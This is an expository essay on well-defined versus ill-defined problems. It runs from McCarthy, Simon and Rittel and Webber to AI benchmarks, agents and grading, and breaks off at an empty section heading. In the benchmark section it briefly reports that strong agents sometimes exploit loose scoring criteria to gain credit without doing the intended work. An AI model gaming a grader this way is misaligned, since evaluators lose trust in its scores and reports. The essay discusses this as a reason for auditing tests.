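# Well-defined and ill-defined problems, and what textbook-style tests show about professional competence

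## What makes a problem well defined

A well-defined problem has a starting point, a goal, a set of permitted steps and a test that separates correct answers from wrong ones. An ill-defined problem leaves at least one of these partly open. Psychologists and computer scientists have used the distinction since the 1950s, and older texts often call the two kinds "well-structured" and "ill-structured". Converting miles into kilometres, solving an equation for x and calculating the trajectory of a rocket are well-defined problems. Working out what happened in the massacre at Hue during the Vietnam War and finding a safe way to dispose of nuclear waste are ill-defined ones. SERC's *Well structured versus Ill structured problems* (2010), a short guide for teachers, takes these examples from the psychologists Patricia King and Karen Kitchener. It also gives the rule of thumb that people respond to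 a well-defined problem with a right answer, and to an ill-defined one with a claim and an argument for it.

Most textbook problem sets in mathematics, science, engineering and business consist of well-defined problems, according to the same guide, and many examinations resemble the textbooks. Clients, patients and employers mostly bring ill-defined problems. Anyone who hires an accountant based on an examination result, or buys an AI system based on a test score, is therefore assuming that success at exercises carries over to the job.

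### The parts of a problem

In a Sudoku puzzle, all four parts are explicit. The starting state is a grid of 81 cells, some already filled with digits. The goal is a full grid. The solver may write a digit from 1 to 9 in an empty cell or erase a digit written earlier. The test is whether each row, column and three-by-three box contains every digit once. The starting state and the allowed steps together determine the *problem space*, which is the set of states a solver can consider and the steps between them. Sudoku's problem space is enormous, but it is clear what belongs in it.

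A problem can have a clear goal but no test for whether a solution meets it. A charity may tell a writer that an appeal letter should move readers to give, yet have no procedure for deciding whether a particular draft will do so. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, lists such a test first among its criteria for a well-defined problem and requires that a machine be able to apply it.

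*Complex Cognition* (2026), a paper on software for visual data analysis, describes the initial conditions of a textbook mathematics problem as basically sufficient and necessary, meaning that the student gets every fact the solution needs and hardly any that it doesn't. A student who has used only two of the three numbers in an exercise therefore has good reason to suspect a mistake. An accountant who has used only some of the papers in a client's box can't infer the same, because the box may include papers the work doesn't require.

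### One problem in two versions

Take an exercise from an introductory finance course: find the present value of three payments of 100, one at the end of each of the next three years, at 8% a year. Present value is the sum today that is worth as much as the later payments, given that money in hand can earn a return. At 8%, 92.59 grows to 100 in a year, so a payment of 100 a year from now is worth 92.59 today. For a payment *t* years away, the student divides 100 by 1.08 to the power *t*:

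100/1.08 + 100/1.08² + 100/1.08³ = 92.59 + 85.73 + 79.38 = 257.71

The three rounded terms add up to 257.70, but the exact terms add up to 257.71. Every student who works correctly gets this figure, and a marker can check it without knowing finance.

A client might instead ask an adviser whether to pay 250 for the same three payments. The formula is the same, but nobody has stated the rate. At 8% the purchase gains 7.71, but at 12% the payments are worth only 240.18 and the purchase loses 9.82. It breaks even at about 9.7%, so the decision depends on whether the client could earn more or less than that on comparable terms elsewhere. The adviser has to ask what else the client would do with the 250, what interest the client pays on debts and how reliable the payer is, and then choose a rate and justify it.

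Suppose next that the third payment is doubtful. If the adviser puts its chance of arriving at 80%, its expected value, discounted at 8%, falls from 79.38 to 63.51, the income is worth 241.83, and the purchase loses 8.17. It would break even if the chance were about 90%. But the 80% is a judgment, and if the 8% rate already includes an allowance for non-payment, the adviser has counted the same risk twice.

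The documents also conflict, since the contract puts each payment at the end of the year and a later letter from the payer puts it at the beginning. Three certain payments, one at the beginning of each year, would be worth 278.33 at 8%, a gain of 28.33. No financial formula can settle which document governs; that takes legal analysis or a call to the payer. Finally, the client mentions needing the 250 back in eighteen months for a deposit on a flat. On the contract's dates, only 100 will have come back by then, so the highest present value may never have been the aim.

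| Part | Exercise | Client's question |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Three certain payments, known dates, a rate of 8% | A doubtful payment, two conflicting documents, no rate |
| Goal | The present value | Perhaps a profit, perhaps cash in eighteen months |
| Permitted steps | Discount each payment and add | Also question the client, ring the payer, take legal advice, haggle over the price |
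| Test of success | The answer equals 257.71 | None at the time, and only a partial one later |

Even after three years, the test is still only partial. If the payer defaults, the advice to buy may still have been sound, given what the adviser could have known.

The client's question can still be answered methodically. Once the adviser has settled on a rate, a probability, a governing document and an aim, the question becomes a textbook exercise. Simon argued that problems in general become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver. Much of the adviser's skill lies in that preparation, which the exercise does not require because the textbook's author has already done it.

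### Difficulty, length and definition

How well defined a problem is depends on how much of it the solver receives ready-made. This can vary while the problem's difficulty (how likely a competent solver is to fail) and length (how much work the solution takes) stay the same. People often confuse these properties, using "ill defined" as if it meant "hard", or "real" as if it meant "long".

Whether a problem is well defined does not depend on how hard it is. Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2, went unproved for more than 350 years, but its meaning was never in doubt. A mechanical proof checker can test a proposed proof, as Simon noted of proofs in formal logic. AI proofs of open conjectures are therefore evidence about well-defined problems, however hard the conjectures were. Most people can choose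 a birthday present for a friend in an afternoon, but the problem is ill defined because there is no list of permitted presents and no test except the friend's reaction.

A problem's length is separate from both its difficulty and how well defined it is. Adding up ten thousand receipts by hand is long, easy and well defined. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long tasks in which AI systems operate ordinary computer programs, is meant to be difficult because the steps in each task depend on one another. It excludes tasks that are long only because they repeat the same work or combine unrelated pieces.

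In education research, Jonassen (2000), in *Toward a design theory of problem solving*, similarly treats structuredness and complexity as different ways in which problems vary, along with how closely a problem belongs to one field. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) extends his scale to AI systems and places theorem proving among the well-structured problems, along with searching a database and modifying a recipe. These activities all have rules but otherwise share very little, and they differ especially in difficulty.

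In practice, harder problems also tend to be longer and less well defined. A month of consulting usually differs from an examination question in all three ways. If an AI system passes the examination but fails at the consulting, the failure alone doesn't show which difference was responsible. A convincing experiment would hold difficulty and length constant and vary only how much the solver knows about what the requester wants.

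### Benchmarks, agents and harnesses

Much of the evidence about AI systems comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", the ability researchers want to measure. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match, so an answer earns credit only if it agrees with the key. Few people care about these word problems for their own sake, so the score is useful to the extent that it supports conclusions about reasoning. Psychologists call that degree of support validity.

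A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, and on a simple benchmark it replies once to each question. Many newer systems are agents. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, describes an agent as a system that pursues a goal autonomously, uses tools such as a web browser and runs in a loop, choosing each step as it goes. A model without tools could work only from what the user typed in, but an agent with access to the client's files could open the contract and the letter, compare the dates, run the calculation in a spreadsheet and draft a reply.

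A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. It gives the model instructions and context, carries out the tool calls the model requests and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent measures the model and the harness together. Changing the harness may therefore change the score. (An evaluation harness is a separate program that hands out tasks, records the agent's steps and grades the results.) The guide also distinguishes an agent's report from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

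### Why test builders prefer well-defined tasks

Tests use well-defined problems largely because they are cheap to grade. A program that compares answers with a key is fast, inexpensive and consistent. Anthropic's comparison of grading methods describes human experts as the standard for quality, but slow and expensive. AI models can also grade open answers, though they cost more than a simple program and need to be calibrated against people. With 257.71 in the key, a computer can mark a million answers for almost nothing, whereas someone who knows finance would have to read each of a thousand letters of advice to the client.

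The same guide also advises that two experts marking a good task should independently reach the same verdict, and that builders should refine any task that falls short. This is sensible advice for anyone designing a test. Applied strictly, it excludes the client's question as it stands, because two competent advisers might well disagree about it.

Fairness between candidates is another reason to define a problem fully. If the examiner has 8% in mind but doesn't state it, candidates who assume 8% pass and candidates who assume 12% fail, and the difference between them is luck. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks on a command line, found the same fault. A task might require a script without specifying where to save it, while the automatic check looked in one particular place, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail. Strong agents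 also sometimes exploit loose scoring criteria to earn credit without completing the intended work, which *OSWorld 2.0* gives as a reason for auditing its tasks.

A test builder could turn the client's question into a usable item by telling candidates to use 8%, treat all the payments as certain, follow the contract and aim for the highest present value. The answer is then "buy, for a gain of 7.71", and a computer can mark it. But the item no longer measures whether the candidate would have noticed that the rate was missing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns more generally that deciding to automate marking can pull evaluators towards whatever machines can score, and away from the ability they set out to measure. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which announces draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency,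 acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose but recommends them to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. According to Smith's summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026), they work best on tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time.

Bean and colleagues measured this preference in a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Exact matching contributed to the score in 81.3% of them and was the only metric in 40.7%, while human ratings contributed in 13.0%. Human examinations and other existing sources supplied material for 38.2%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These proportions may have changed since 2024. The review also gives an example of an examination's format affecting what a score means. The AIME, an American mathematics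 competition, bars calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers.

Leaving tasks open also has drawbacks. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing ways of scoring such tasks do not reliably show what a model can do. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) favour long, messy tasks in real settings, which experts assess by reading the record of the agent's work, but they acknowledge that these tests are expensive. One attempt at publishing a simple iPhone application cost about $1,000, and an experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) cost about $20,000. Such trials are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. With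 so few runs, chance variation can exceed the difference between two agents, so the trials cannot reliably rank them.

A narrow test may still predict well. An adviser who cannot discount three payments will probably not advise the client well either, so failure at the exercise is informative. Success is informative only if those who master the exercise also tend to ask about the rate. That is plausible for people, who often learn both in the same training, but much less certain for AI systems. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can mislead in either direction. Developers can optimise a system for any task precise enough to go into a benchmark, and the system may then excel at the test without gaining the wider ability. A capable agent may also fail for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a website blocking it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software.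 The question to settle with evidence is how far success at well-defined problems predicts success at ill-defined ones, in people and in AI systems, after allowing for differences in difficulty and length.

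## How the distinction was drawn and disputed

In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), the computer scientist John McCarthy called a problem well defined if a machine could test any proposed solution and would confirm a correct one after a finite number of steps. The machine did not have to reject wrong answers in finite time. Suppose the task is to find a computer program that eventually stops. Running a candidate confirms it once it stops, but someone watching a program that is still running can't tell whether it ever will.

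McCarthy's title describes what it means to solve such a problem. A test is a function that takes a proposed solution and returns whether it is correct, and the solver has to work backward from the result "correct" to a solution that produces it. Anyone can check in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding the factors of 8,051 requires a search, and trying the prime numbers in order reaches 83 on the twenty-third attempt.

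In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky adopted McCarthy's definition and concluded that all well-defined problems are in one sense trivial, because a program can generate every possible answer and test each one until it finds a solution, if there is one. In practice the search usually takes far too long. Minsky put the number of move choices in a full search at about 10⁴⁰ for checkers and 10¹²⁰ for chess, and thought that even a computer made from every particle in the galaxy would be too slow for chess. Checkers was already well defined when Minsky wrote, but a program that would never lose came much later. According to Reed (2015), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer announced one in 2007, after hundreds of computers had worked for nearly two decades through 500 billion billion arrangements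 of the pieces.

Minsky also considered a weaker kind of test, a "comparator" that picks the better of any two attempts. An editor may be able to do this with drafts of a charity appeal without being able to tell whether any draft is good enough. Minsky argued that a comparator doesn't make a problem well defined, because it sets no goal. If its results are transitive, meaning that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, then progress is at least defined, and a machine can look for the best attempt it can find within a time limit. But unless the machine also has some way to identify which new attempts resemble the successful old ones, using a comparator is no better than trying everything.

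### The composer and the open constraint

Minsky defined well-defined problems and treated all others as ill-defined. Walter Reitman, a psychologist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, tried to describe the ill-defined ones. Around 1960 he and the pianist Marta Sánchez recorded a composer thinking aloud at the piano while writing a fugue, a piece in which several melodic lines imitate one theme. Bell (2020), in *On fugues and functionalism*, reconstructs the study from the 150-page transcript, which covers at least five sessions and includes a gap of a month or more.

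Early in the work the composer needed a second melody to go with the theme. He tried one based on "enlarged syncopation" and dropped it at once because it repeated the theme too closely. The objection came from a theme he had chosen himself, not from any instruction, and with another theme the same melody might have been acceptable. Reitman used the term "constraint proliferation" for the way each decision creates new requirements for later ones. The requirement that the music be "pianistic", or suited to the instrument and the hands, also appeared only once the composer was at work.

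The main requirement at the outset was that the result be a fugue. Reitman called this an *open constraint*, one that is stated but not filled in. The solver fills it in by breaking it into parts, much as a grammar breaks a sentence into subject and predicate. In a passage that Simon quotes from Reitman's 1965 book *Cognition and Thought*, "fugue" becomes exposition, development and conclusion, the exposition becomes thematic material and countermaterial, and the thematic material becomes a motive and its development. The composer supplies content at every level, so two composers who begin with the same instruction can end up working on quite different problems.

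Reitman had set out to fit the transcript into the General Problem Solver, or GPS, a program that Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and the programmer J. C. Shaw had developed in the late 1950s. GPS worked by means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, identified a difference between them, used a table to find operations that reduce that kind of difference, and applied one. Someone had to give it the table, the operations, the possible differences, the terms for describing states, and either a description of the goal or a test for it.

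Puzzles suit this method. In the 1970s, Reed and Simon studied one in which five missionaries and five cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds three, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries in the boat or on either bank. The difference to reduce is the number of people on the wrong side, and the operations are boat trips. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings. The method can be stated in full because the puzzle's author has supplied everything it needs. *The Problem with Problems* objects that a start state and a goal make only a puzzle, since the description doesn't include what is wrong with the start or what makes the goal attractive.

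Reitman found that the early versions of GPS could not handle important parts of what the composer did. GPS worked on one thing at a time, while the composer moved between parts of the piece and followed ideas that interrupted him. Reitman responded with a program called Argus, in which several concepts could be active at once and interruption was part of the basic design. Bell (2021), in *Two Musical Episodes at the Piano Keyboard*, connects the name with the many-eyed giant of Greek myth.

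The fugue study provides detailed but narrow evidence. It followed one composer on one piece, and he complained that having to talk made it hard to think freely. The tape and transcript also omitted his gestures. Reitman acknowledged that a program able to compose a fugue was still years away, so he had shown that GPS was a poor model of the composer, but not that Argus could do the composer's job. Still, a single case is enough to show that a solver can create most of a problem's requirements while solving it.

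### Strong and weak methods

Newell proposed a different criterion in 1969. As Simon summarises it, ill-structured problems are those for which only weak methods are available. A weak method assumes little about the problem, so it applies widely but gives little assurance of success in any one case. Trying possibilities and testing them is a weak method, and so is means-ends analysis. The quadratic formula is a strong method, which solves every quadratic equation but no other kind of problem.

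Newell's and McCarthy's criteria can classify the same problem differently. Mathematicians had no general method for cubic equations until the sixteenth century. Anyone before then could have confirmed that x = 2 solves x³ + 6x = 20, since 8 + 12 = 20, so the problem was well defined in McCarthy's sense. It stopped being ill structured in Newell's sense when Italian mathematicians found a formula, although the equation itself had not changed.

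This makes Newell's version useful for describing what a solver can do, but less useful for distinguishing hard problems from ill-defined ones. On his account, a conjecture that is stated exactly but that no one knows how to approach would count as ill structured. An examiner who wants to know whether candidates can cope with missing goals or facts needs to ask McCarthy's question about the test and Reitman's about who supplies the constraints.

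### Simon's six criteria

Simon took up both lines of thought in 1973. He compared the term "ill structured problem" to "UFO" because each covers whatever has failed to fit another category. He did not think anyone could formally define a well-structured problem either, and offered six characteristics that people had proposed. A problem could have more or fewer of them. The table puts them in plain words and gives his verdicts on three activities.

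| Criterion | Proving a theorem in logic | Playing chess | Designing a house |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definite test that a machine can apply | Met, with a proof checker | A best move exists in principle, but players must rely on estimates | No test at the start |
| A problem space that holds the start, the goal and every state the solver may consider | Met only if the solver never considers expressions that break the logic's grammar | Same reservation | No limit on what the architect may consider |
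| A clear set of steps, including illegal ones the solver may consider | Legal steps are clear, other steps are open | Same reservation | Absent |
| Room in the space for any knowledge the solver may acquire | Doubtful, because helpful ideas can come from outside the logic | Same reservation | Absent |
| An exact account of what the solver's actions do in the world | Met, since no outside world is involved | Calculation only predicts how the real game will go | Drawings and models predict the building imperfectly |
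| All of the above with a practicable amount of computing and searching | Usually met for single steps, though a whole proof may take too long to find | Not met for finding the best move | Some relevant knowledge turns up late, or by accident |

Even for theorem proving, which looks like the safest example of a well-structured problem, it is hard to specify what knowledge the solver may use. A person proving a theorem may reason about the logic from outside, use a table of truth values as a model, or borrow the plan of another proof. In a well-known puzzle that shows why such knowledge matters, two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Considering only placements of dominoes leads to an enormous search, but a solver who thinks of the colours can see almost immediately that no covering exists.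 Every domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

The colours were not part of the space of domino placements. If a well-structured problem must list all usable knowledge in advance, a problem solved by a new idea of this kind is ill structured, at least for a solver who must think of the idea. Simon did not believe that only humans could do this, and pointed to programs that already reasoned by analogy or about the logic itself.

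Simon objected to treating chess as a well-structured problem because a machine can't compute in practice everything it could compute in principle. A program of the time replaced "the best move" with the move that scored highest on an approximate formula. Maximising the formula was a well-structured problem, but it was not the same problem as winning the game. A real move can't be taken back, and the opponent's reply may differ from the one the program predicted, so the player has to keep redefining the problem. Simon concluded that chess was well structured "in the small", while a player considers one move, and ill structured over a whole game.

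In 1973 Simon could point out that the best chess programs played only modestly well and that theorem provers usually failed on difficult theorems. Chess programs have since overtaken every human player, and AI systems have proved conjectures that had long been open. These advances don't change the problems' status under McCarthy's definition, but they make some problems better structured for machines under Simon's, which depends partly on the solver's power. Anyone who uses Simon's criteria to sort test questions into well structured and ill structured therefore has to specify the solver.

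### Designing a house and a battleship

Simon's main example is an architect who designs a house without using a standard plan. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget. Further conversation adds detail, but the goals remain far from complete. No list could cover every option that might come to the architect's mind. The house could be a geodesic dome or an A-frame, built of marble or reinforced concrete, and the architect might begin from the floor plan or the façade.

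The architect gets started all the same, because the word "house" brings some of the missing structure out of memory. A house needs a floor plan and a structure; the structure needs support, roofing and utilities; the utilities include heating. The thought of heating brings up further requirements, and Simon gives a target of 70 degrees Fahrenheit indoors when it is 5 below zero outside. From there the architect can calculate. Suppose the house has 2,000 square feet of outside wall, and each square foot loses 0.1 BTU, a unit of heat, per hour for every degree of difference. Leaving out the roof and the floor, the heating has to supply

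0.1 × 2,000 × 75 = 15,000 BTU per hour.

This is a textbook exercise, and the architect arrived at it from a request that resembled no exercise at all.

Solving the parts of a design separately is risky because they affect one another. If the architect later replaces 200 square feet of wall with glass that loses heat ten times as fast, the remaining wall loses 13,500 BTU per hour and the glass 15,000, for a total of 28,500. The heating system, correctly sized for the original design, is now far too small. Simon warned that later changes tend to undo solutions to separate parts in this way, and that the architect may have forgotten the reasons for those solutions. Some requirements never come to mind. Simon thought that much of an architect's training goes into learning to divide the work so that the parts interfere with one another as little as possible, and to settle early the decisions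 that affect everything else.

Simon turned this description into a design for a machine with two main components. A problem solver such as GPS works on a small, well-structured problem. Meanwhile, a recognition system monitors the current state of the work, detects familiar features, and retrieves related knowledge from a large long-term memory. This knowledge may be a new requirement, subgoal or source of alternatives. It changes the problem, and the solver resumes work on the changed version. Facts from outside can enter in the same way, as when a robot detects that its action did not have the predicted effect.

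According to Simon, the alternation is necessary because the solver works serially and can use only a little information at a time. Gathering all the relevant knowledge at the outset wouldn't help, since the solver would still have to find the right piece at each moment. To an observer, the problem would still seem to keep changing.

Simon took a real case from an account of battleship design that the British naval administrator Sir Oswyn Murray published in 1923. The First Sea Lord and his assistant lay down the speed, range, guns and armour they want, and the Director of Naval Construction prepares rough schemes with forecasts of size and cost. Once the Sea Lords have agreed on the general lines, the engineers place the machinery, the ordnance department places the guns and magazines, and later the torpedo, electrical, signalling and navigation departments add their requirements. About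 fourteen departments help settle the final details. Towards the end they usually find that their requirements overlap and can't all be met, so they hold conferences, agree on compromises, and send the design to the Board for approval. In this case the long-term memory is spread across departments, and consulting a specialist takes the place of recalling a fact. Each department's task looks fairly well structured, but Simon judged that the process as a whole satisfies none of the six criteria.

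From these cases he concluded that the boundary is vague and fluid, and that which kind a problem counts as depends on the solver as well as on the problem. Any problem will look ill structured to a serial solver with a very large store of possibly relevant knowledge. The size of that store might be the only difference between the two kinds. He therefore saw no reason to think that AI would need entirely new kinds of mechanism for ill-structured problems.

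Simon had not built the machine he described, and he largely reconstructed the architect's thoughts himself, modelling them on Reitman's composer. He did have working programs that contained parts of the scheme, including a chess program from the 1950s in which features of the position called up suitable moves. He found that a very large memory that could repeatedly change the problem was still missing or undeveloped, and he admitted that building one might reveal unforeseeable difficulties. Language models trained on vast amounts of text now have something like that memory, though their design differs greatly from GPS with a retrieval system attached.

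Simon also addressed the complaint that the real problem solving happens while somebody is giving a problem its structure, and that what follows is routine. He and Newell had replied that if this were so, a person who received several tasks of one type would find only the first to be a problem. Their reply shows that solving a structured problem also takes work, but it is little help in judging how a profession's work divides between structuring and solving. Simon conceded that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them once they are structured. An examination made of prepared problems therefore samples only that fraction of the work.

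### Forty years of evidence on Simon's claim

Reed, a psychologist, returned to Simon's article more than forty years later. He compared research on puzzles, insight problems, classroom exercises and design, looking at how people represent each kind of problem, search for a solution, use analogies and apply *schemas*. A schema is a general pattern in memory that lets someone recognise a new case as one of a familiar type. In support of Simon, Reed concluded that the same principles apply to all these problems, but in different ways as the problems become more ill structured.

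Some of the studies Reed reviews use puzzles that leave unclear which steps are allowed. In one, people must correct a false equation in Roman numerals made of matchsticks by moving a single match. For IV = III + III, they move the first match to the other side of the V to get VI. For III = III + III, the solution is to turn the plus sign into a second equals sign, which gives III = III = III. People found this type the hardest until the experimenters told them that two equals signs were allowed, and then it was as easy as the others. Reed classes the second puzzle as ill structured because an equation with two equals signs is questionable. The experiment comes close to isolating the effect of a problem's definition on its difficulty, but telling people that the step is allowed also gives them a strong hint about the answer.

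Other results bear on the recognition system, on which Simon's account depends heavily. Students read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. They then tried to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Many students could use the story when prompted, but they did not see the similarity on their own. In later experiments, people read two such stories and described how they were alike. This encouraged them to form a general schema, which they could then apply to the tumour without a prompt. People can therefore have the relevant knowledge without noticing that a situation calls for it, and an examination question that names the method removes the need to notice.

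Insight problems also show that having a clear test for the answer doesn't always let solvers know how close they are to it. In one study, people working on problems with a specific goal and clear steps rated themselves closer to the answer as they approached it. On insight problems, the ratings rose only shortly before the solution. Minsky had described something similar in machines. On a difficult problem, most small changes make no difference to the score, so the score rarely guides the search.

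"The same principles, applied differently" is a modest conclusion. A framework made of representation, search, analogy and schemas can describe most thinking, so its fit with design is weak evidence that puzzle solving and design draw on the same abilities. Öllinger and Goel, in *Problem Solving*, hold that the information-processing account has limits and extend it to deal with insight. Studies in which designers think aloud test the account more directly. Simon could be right that one kind of mechanism handles both sorts of problem even if people, or AI systems, that do well on one sort do badly on the other.

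There is less argument about the boundary itself. Le, Loll and Pinkwart (2013), in *Operationalizing the Continuum between Well-Defined and Ill-Defined Problems for Educational Technology*, report that most researchers see a continuum with no sharp line. Nye, Boyce and Sottilare, in *Defining the Ill-Defined*, a chapter on software that tutors students, add that researchers have not agreed on guidelines for dividing whole subjects into the two kinds. Nye and his colleagues think the attempt is misguided because nearly every subject contains both kinds of task. Accounting, for example, includes both exercises with one answer and engagements with no single answer, so calling the whole profession ill defined tells an examiner very little.

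### Wicked problems and professional practice

In the same year as Simon's article, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, published a much less hopeful account, *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), a revision of a 1969 paper. They called the problems of public policy "wicked" and contrasted them with the "tame" problems of science and engineering. They meant that the problems are treacherous, not that anyone involved is evil.

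Three of the properties they listed matter most here. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, it has no stopping rule, and its solutions are better or worse, whereas those of a tame problem are true or false. In a town with a congested main road, residents who blame a lack of road space will tend to favour a bypass, while those who blame too many car journeys will tend to favour better buses or new homes nearer to people's jobs. The way the planners state the problem therefore favours one remedy over others. They can always commission another study or consider another scheme, and they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. If they build a bypass, drivers may call it a success and the people who now live beside it may call it a disaster, without either group being wrong about the facts.

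Rittel and Webber trace the difficulty to disagreement about values. They argue that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness, so a policy can't be meaningfully correct or false. In their view, calling a solution "optimal" makes sense only after imposing severe qualifications.

Even judgments of better and worse can fail to provide Minsky's comparator, as a voting result that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century shows. Suppose the town has three equally large groups. From best to worst, the first ranks the schemes bypass, buses, new homes; the second ranks them buses, new homes, bypass; and the third ranks them new homes, bypass, buses. Two groups out of three then prefer the bypass to buses, two prefer buses to homes, and two prefer homes to the bypass. These majority preferences form a circle, so whichever scheme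 the town adopts, most residents would rather have one of the others. Such circles don't arise in every dispute, but where one does, majority comparison gives no consistent meaning to progress, let alone success.

Donald Schön, a philosopher who studied professional education at MIT, applied a related criticism to the professions in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). He rejected the view that professionals mainly apply scientific knowledge to problems that are already defined, which he called "technical rationality". Practitioners meet troubling situations and must first turn them into problems by deciding what to attend to and what would count as an improvement. He called this work "problem setting". Engineers can use established techniques to build a road once they have decided what road to build, but that decision involves geography, finance and politics. If the finished road ruins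 a neighbourhood, they again face a situation that no technique covers.

Schön also watched how practitioners set problems. In one of his cases, an architecture student was stuck trying to fit a school to an awkward slope. Her teacher suggested imposing a geometry of his own on the site, seeing what followed, and breaking it later if necessary. He was adding a constraint, much as Reitman's composer had, and treating it as an experiment. Schön objected that Simon's science of design could begin only after someone had extracted a well-formed problem from the situation. This criticism applies less well to Simon's 1973 article, which is mainly about that extraction. Simon's account contains little about the moment when a designer decides that a consistent, workable problem is the wrong one to solve.

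### Concepts that need recharacterising

Some problems are ill defined for reasons other than missing facts or conflicting values. In *Concepts, Structures, and Goals*, Lynch, Ashley and colleagues (2009) locate the difficulty in the problem's terms. They call a problem ill defined when essential concepts, relations or criteria are unspecified or underspecified, open-textured, or intractable, so that the solver has to "recharacterize" them. An open-textured concept has some clear cases and others that its meaning doesn't settle.

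Law has many such concepts. A speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour states in advance which fact decides the case, but a duty to drive safely doesn't, because safe driving depends on the weather, the traffic and what one may reasonably expect of a driver. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or an electric scooter.

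The lawyers in a scooter case may agree on every fact. One recharacterises "vehicle" as anything with a motor that carries a person, arguing that the rule protects people on foot. The other argues that the rule means traffic that needs a road, and that a scooter is closer to a bicycle. Either reading is simple to apply once the court adopts it, but justifying one over the other is hard. A good answer in a law examination also has to justify its reading, and a marker can reward that reasoning without an answer key that lists "covered" or "not covered" as correct.

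Lynch and colleagues regard ill-definedness as an open-textured concept with no single fixed definition, and offer theirs as the most suitable for research on AI in education. Their definition has one clear advantage over a list of missing parts, because it names something the solver must do. A candidate must supply a reading of "vehicle" and defend it, so applying the first reading that comes to mind misses the problem.

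### Where the accounts conflict

Simon and Rittel and Webber mostly answer different questions, so they contradict each other less than they may seem to. Simon asks what process could produce a solution when the problem starts out incomplete, while Rittel and Webber ask whether anyone could show that the solution is right. A planning office could follow Simon's loop from start to finish, with residents and specialists adding requirements as they notice them, and produce a workable plan for the congested town, but the town would still have no neutral test of the plan. Human planners have always worked without such a test, so the lack of one does not prevent a machine from drawing up plans.

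Rittel and Webber's view conflicts with Simon's suggestion that the size of the knowledge base may be all that separates the two kinds of problem. Even if the planners knew exactly what each scheme would do to traffic, rents, noise and health, drivers and residents could still rank the schemes differently, because they care about different effects. More knowledge would reduce only the part of the dispute that rests on false predictions. On this point Rittel and Webber have the better argument.

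Simon's battleship example shows why he could overlook disagreement about purpose. The Admiralty's departments looked for compromises that would "least impair the value of the ship", as Murray put it, and the Board could approve the result. People in the same navy can disagree about guns and armour but still share a rough idea of what a battleship is for. A town council can also approve a bypass, but the vote only decides what the town will do. It doesn't show that the losing side was wrong.

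Much professional work is closer to the battleship example than to the bypass example. A client who wants investment advice can usually say what the money is for, and has more authority to decide that than any single resident has to decide what the bypass is for. The problem is ill defined at first, but a few good questions can remove much of the doubt. Rittel and Webber's strongest claims apply to work that affects people with conflicting interests, and should not be extended to every letter, design or set of accounts that lacks an answer key.

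Nye and colleagues distinguish two reasons why experts may disagree in the cases in between. The task may be underspecified. For example, one programmer prefers short code and another prefers extensive documentation, but both might give the same verdict if told which mattered more. Or the experts may disagree about the goal itself, so that one calls an outcome a triumph and the other calls it a failure. The chapter's example is a stable government in Afghanistan, which meant one thing to the United States and another to the Taliban. Disagreement between two graders is therefore ambiguous until someone states the goal in full and asks them again.

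The difference affects both teaching and testing. Nye and colleagues point out that if nobody can say which of two outcomes is better, a tutoring program has no basis for calling anything an error, so it can't correct students. The few tutoring programs for subjects with disputed goals, such as ethics and legal argument, tend to focus on how students study a question and leave the conclusion open.

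## Laboratory experiments on people

Even if Simon was right about a shared mechanism, solving ill-defined problems could still be a separate ability in people. Psychologists look for separate abilities by comparing the correlations between scores on different tasks. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no connection. Suppose a group of people complete two sets of exercises and write two letters of advice on unrelated subjects. If giving advice is a separate ability, the scores on the two letters should correlate more strongly with each other than with the scores on the exercises. A low correlation between letters and exercises is not enough to show a separate ability, since the two letters may correlate just as weakly with each other.

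### Reports of separate abilities

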